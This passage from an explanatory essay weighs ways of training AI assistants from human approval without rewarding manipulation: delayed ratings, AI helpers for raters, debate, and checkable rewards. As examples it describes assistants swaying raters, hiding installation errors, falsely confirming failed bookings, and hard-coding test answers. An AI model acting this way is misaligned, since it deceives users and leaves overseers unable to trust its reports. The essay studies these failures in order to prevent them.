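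Farquhar and colleagues object that feedback based on outcomes brings back the problem MONA is meant to solve. If the reward depends on later events, the system can earn more reward by influencing them, including the person's state of mind when they give the rating. This can happen even when the outcome is simulated, as the hidden signals showed when they returned in the loan task. Farquhar and colleagues would prefer to keep forecasts and deal with persuasive single answers by improving the judge.

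Which risk is greater depends on how easily the system can affect the later rating. Delayed ratings should work well when a chatbot promises a customer a television feature, because the customer will notice if it is missing, whatever the chatbot said. They should work badly for Bob, who is happier with conspiracy theories after a month than on the first day. The Claude users who adopted false beliefs and still gave a thumbs-up might well have given the same rating a month later.

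Delaying the rating also creates practical problems. Many users won't come back to rate an old answer, and those who do may be unusually pleased or angry. Developers also have to work out which of many replies led to the outcome. Simulating the outcome avoids the wait, but the rating is then only as good as the simulation.

### Giving raters better information

Developers can also give raters an AI assistant that could look up a claim, run extra tests on a program or point out what an answer omits. In a method called *amplification*, a model answers easier subquestions, and the rater combines the answers into a judgement on a harder question.

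The installation example shows roughly how good such help has to be. Suppose a tool searches for hidden errors and reports a fraction $q$ of them to the rater, who otherwise interprets silent logs as before. Hiding errors then appears to be worth $4.5-1.5q$ points, while reporting them is worth 3.5, so honesty scores higher only if the tool catches more than two-thirds of hidden errors. If the rater knows how good the tool is and trusts silent logs more as a result, the requirement rises to 80%. A tool that finds half of the hidden errors would make the rater better informed, but the assistant would still learn to hide them.

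The AI that helps the rater can also mislead them. It is a kind of consultant, and the experiments with AI judges show how badly a confidently wrong consultant can mislead a judge. A helper trained on approval could learn to give reassuring checks for the same reason that the original model gave reassuring answers.

Replacing the human rater with an AI may only reproduce the human's weaknesses. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites evidence that strong AI judges agree with human preferences more than 80% of the time.

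### Replacing approval with something checkable

If a fact can settle whether an answer was good, developers can base the reward on that fact instead of on the rater's approval. For example, they can check whether a booking exists in the restaurant's system or whether a television has the promised resolution, and a persuasive message can't change either fact.

Checking whether a task was done doesn't by itself discourage an assistant from lying about it. Suppose a booking assistant earns 1 point when a reservation exists and nothing otherwise. When the booking system fails, admitting the failure and falsely confirming the reservation both earn nothing. If users' ratings count even slightly, the false confirmation earns more. To prevent this, the developer has to compare what the assistant said with the record and penalise a mismatch by more than the lie gains in approval.

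Models can also exploit checks. In Farquhar and colleagues' programming task, a model could write a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected answers without solving the problem. MONA can't prevent this, because the exploit takes only one step. A narrow check can make faults harder for people to find, as it did in Wen and colleagues' programming task. Tests that the model can't see or influence are harder to exploit.

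Much of what people ask chatbots has no such record. A company would usually have to ask the speaker whether her presentation went well. Questions such as whether she should forgive a friend, or whether a poem is any good, may never have an answer that anyone can look up, so developers still depend on somebody's judgement for them.
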